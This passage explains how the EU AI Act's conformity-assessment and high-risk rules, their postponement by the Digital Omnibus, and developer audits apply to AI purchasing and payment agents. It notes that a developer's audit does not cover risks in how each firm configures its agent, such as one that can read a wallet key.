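A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For example, yearly retraining of an AI system that a lender uses to decide which people get loans doesn't count if the provider described the retraining and its effects in the original assessment. The provider would need a new assessment if it replaced the underlying model without having planned to and the system became less accurate.

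A change in what the system reads does not count as modifying it. If fraudsters invented a new kind of loan application that misled the system, the original assessment would remain legally valid, and only monitoring could reveal the problem. The provider might also miss a modification if another company supplied the model and changed it without notice.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

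Most shopping and payment agents won't have these duties even then. The list includes judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not buying goods or making payments. Trading isn't on it either, although the classification is subject to annual review, as Macfarlanes notes. The purchasing agent therefore wouldn't need a conformity assessment to order paper. If the firm also let it rank job applicants, that use would normally be high-risk.

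The omission is reasonable when an agent buys stationery for a firm, since the possible loss is small and falls mostly on the firm. It is harder to defend when an agent manages someone's savings, because a mistake could do as much harm as being refused a loan.

### Audits of model developers

Other laws regulate the companies that develop AI models. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. In Illinois, SB 315 will impose audit duties on model developers from 2028.

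These laws could help a firm that buys an agent. The firm has no practical way to examine how a developer trains a model or protects it from theft, but an auditor with access to the developer can do so once for all the developer's customers.

But such an audit covers the developer, not each agent that holds a wallet. Thousands of firms may build purchasing agents on the same model, each with its own tools, mailboxes and card settings. If one firm lets its agent read the key to a $40,000 wallet, the developer's auditor has no reason to know. The firm has to find that fault itself or pay someone else to look for it.
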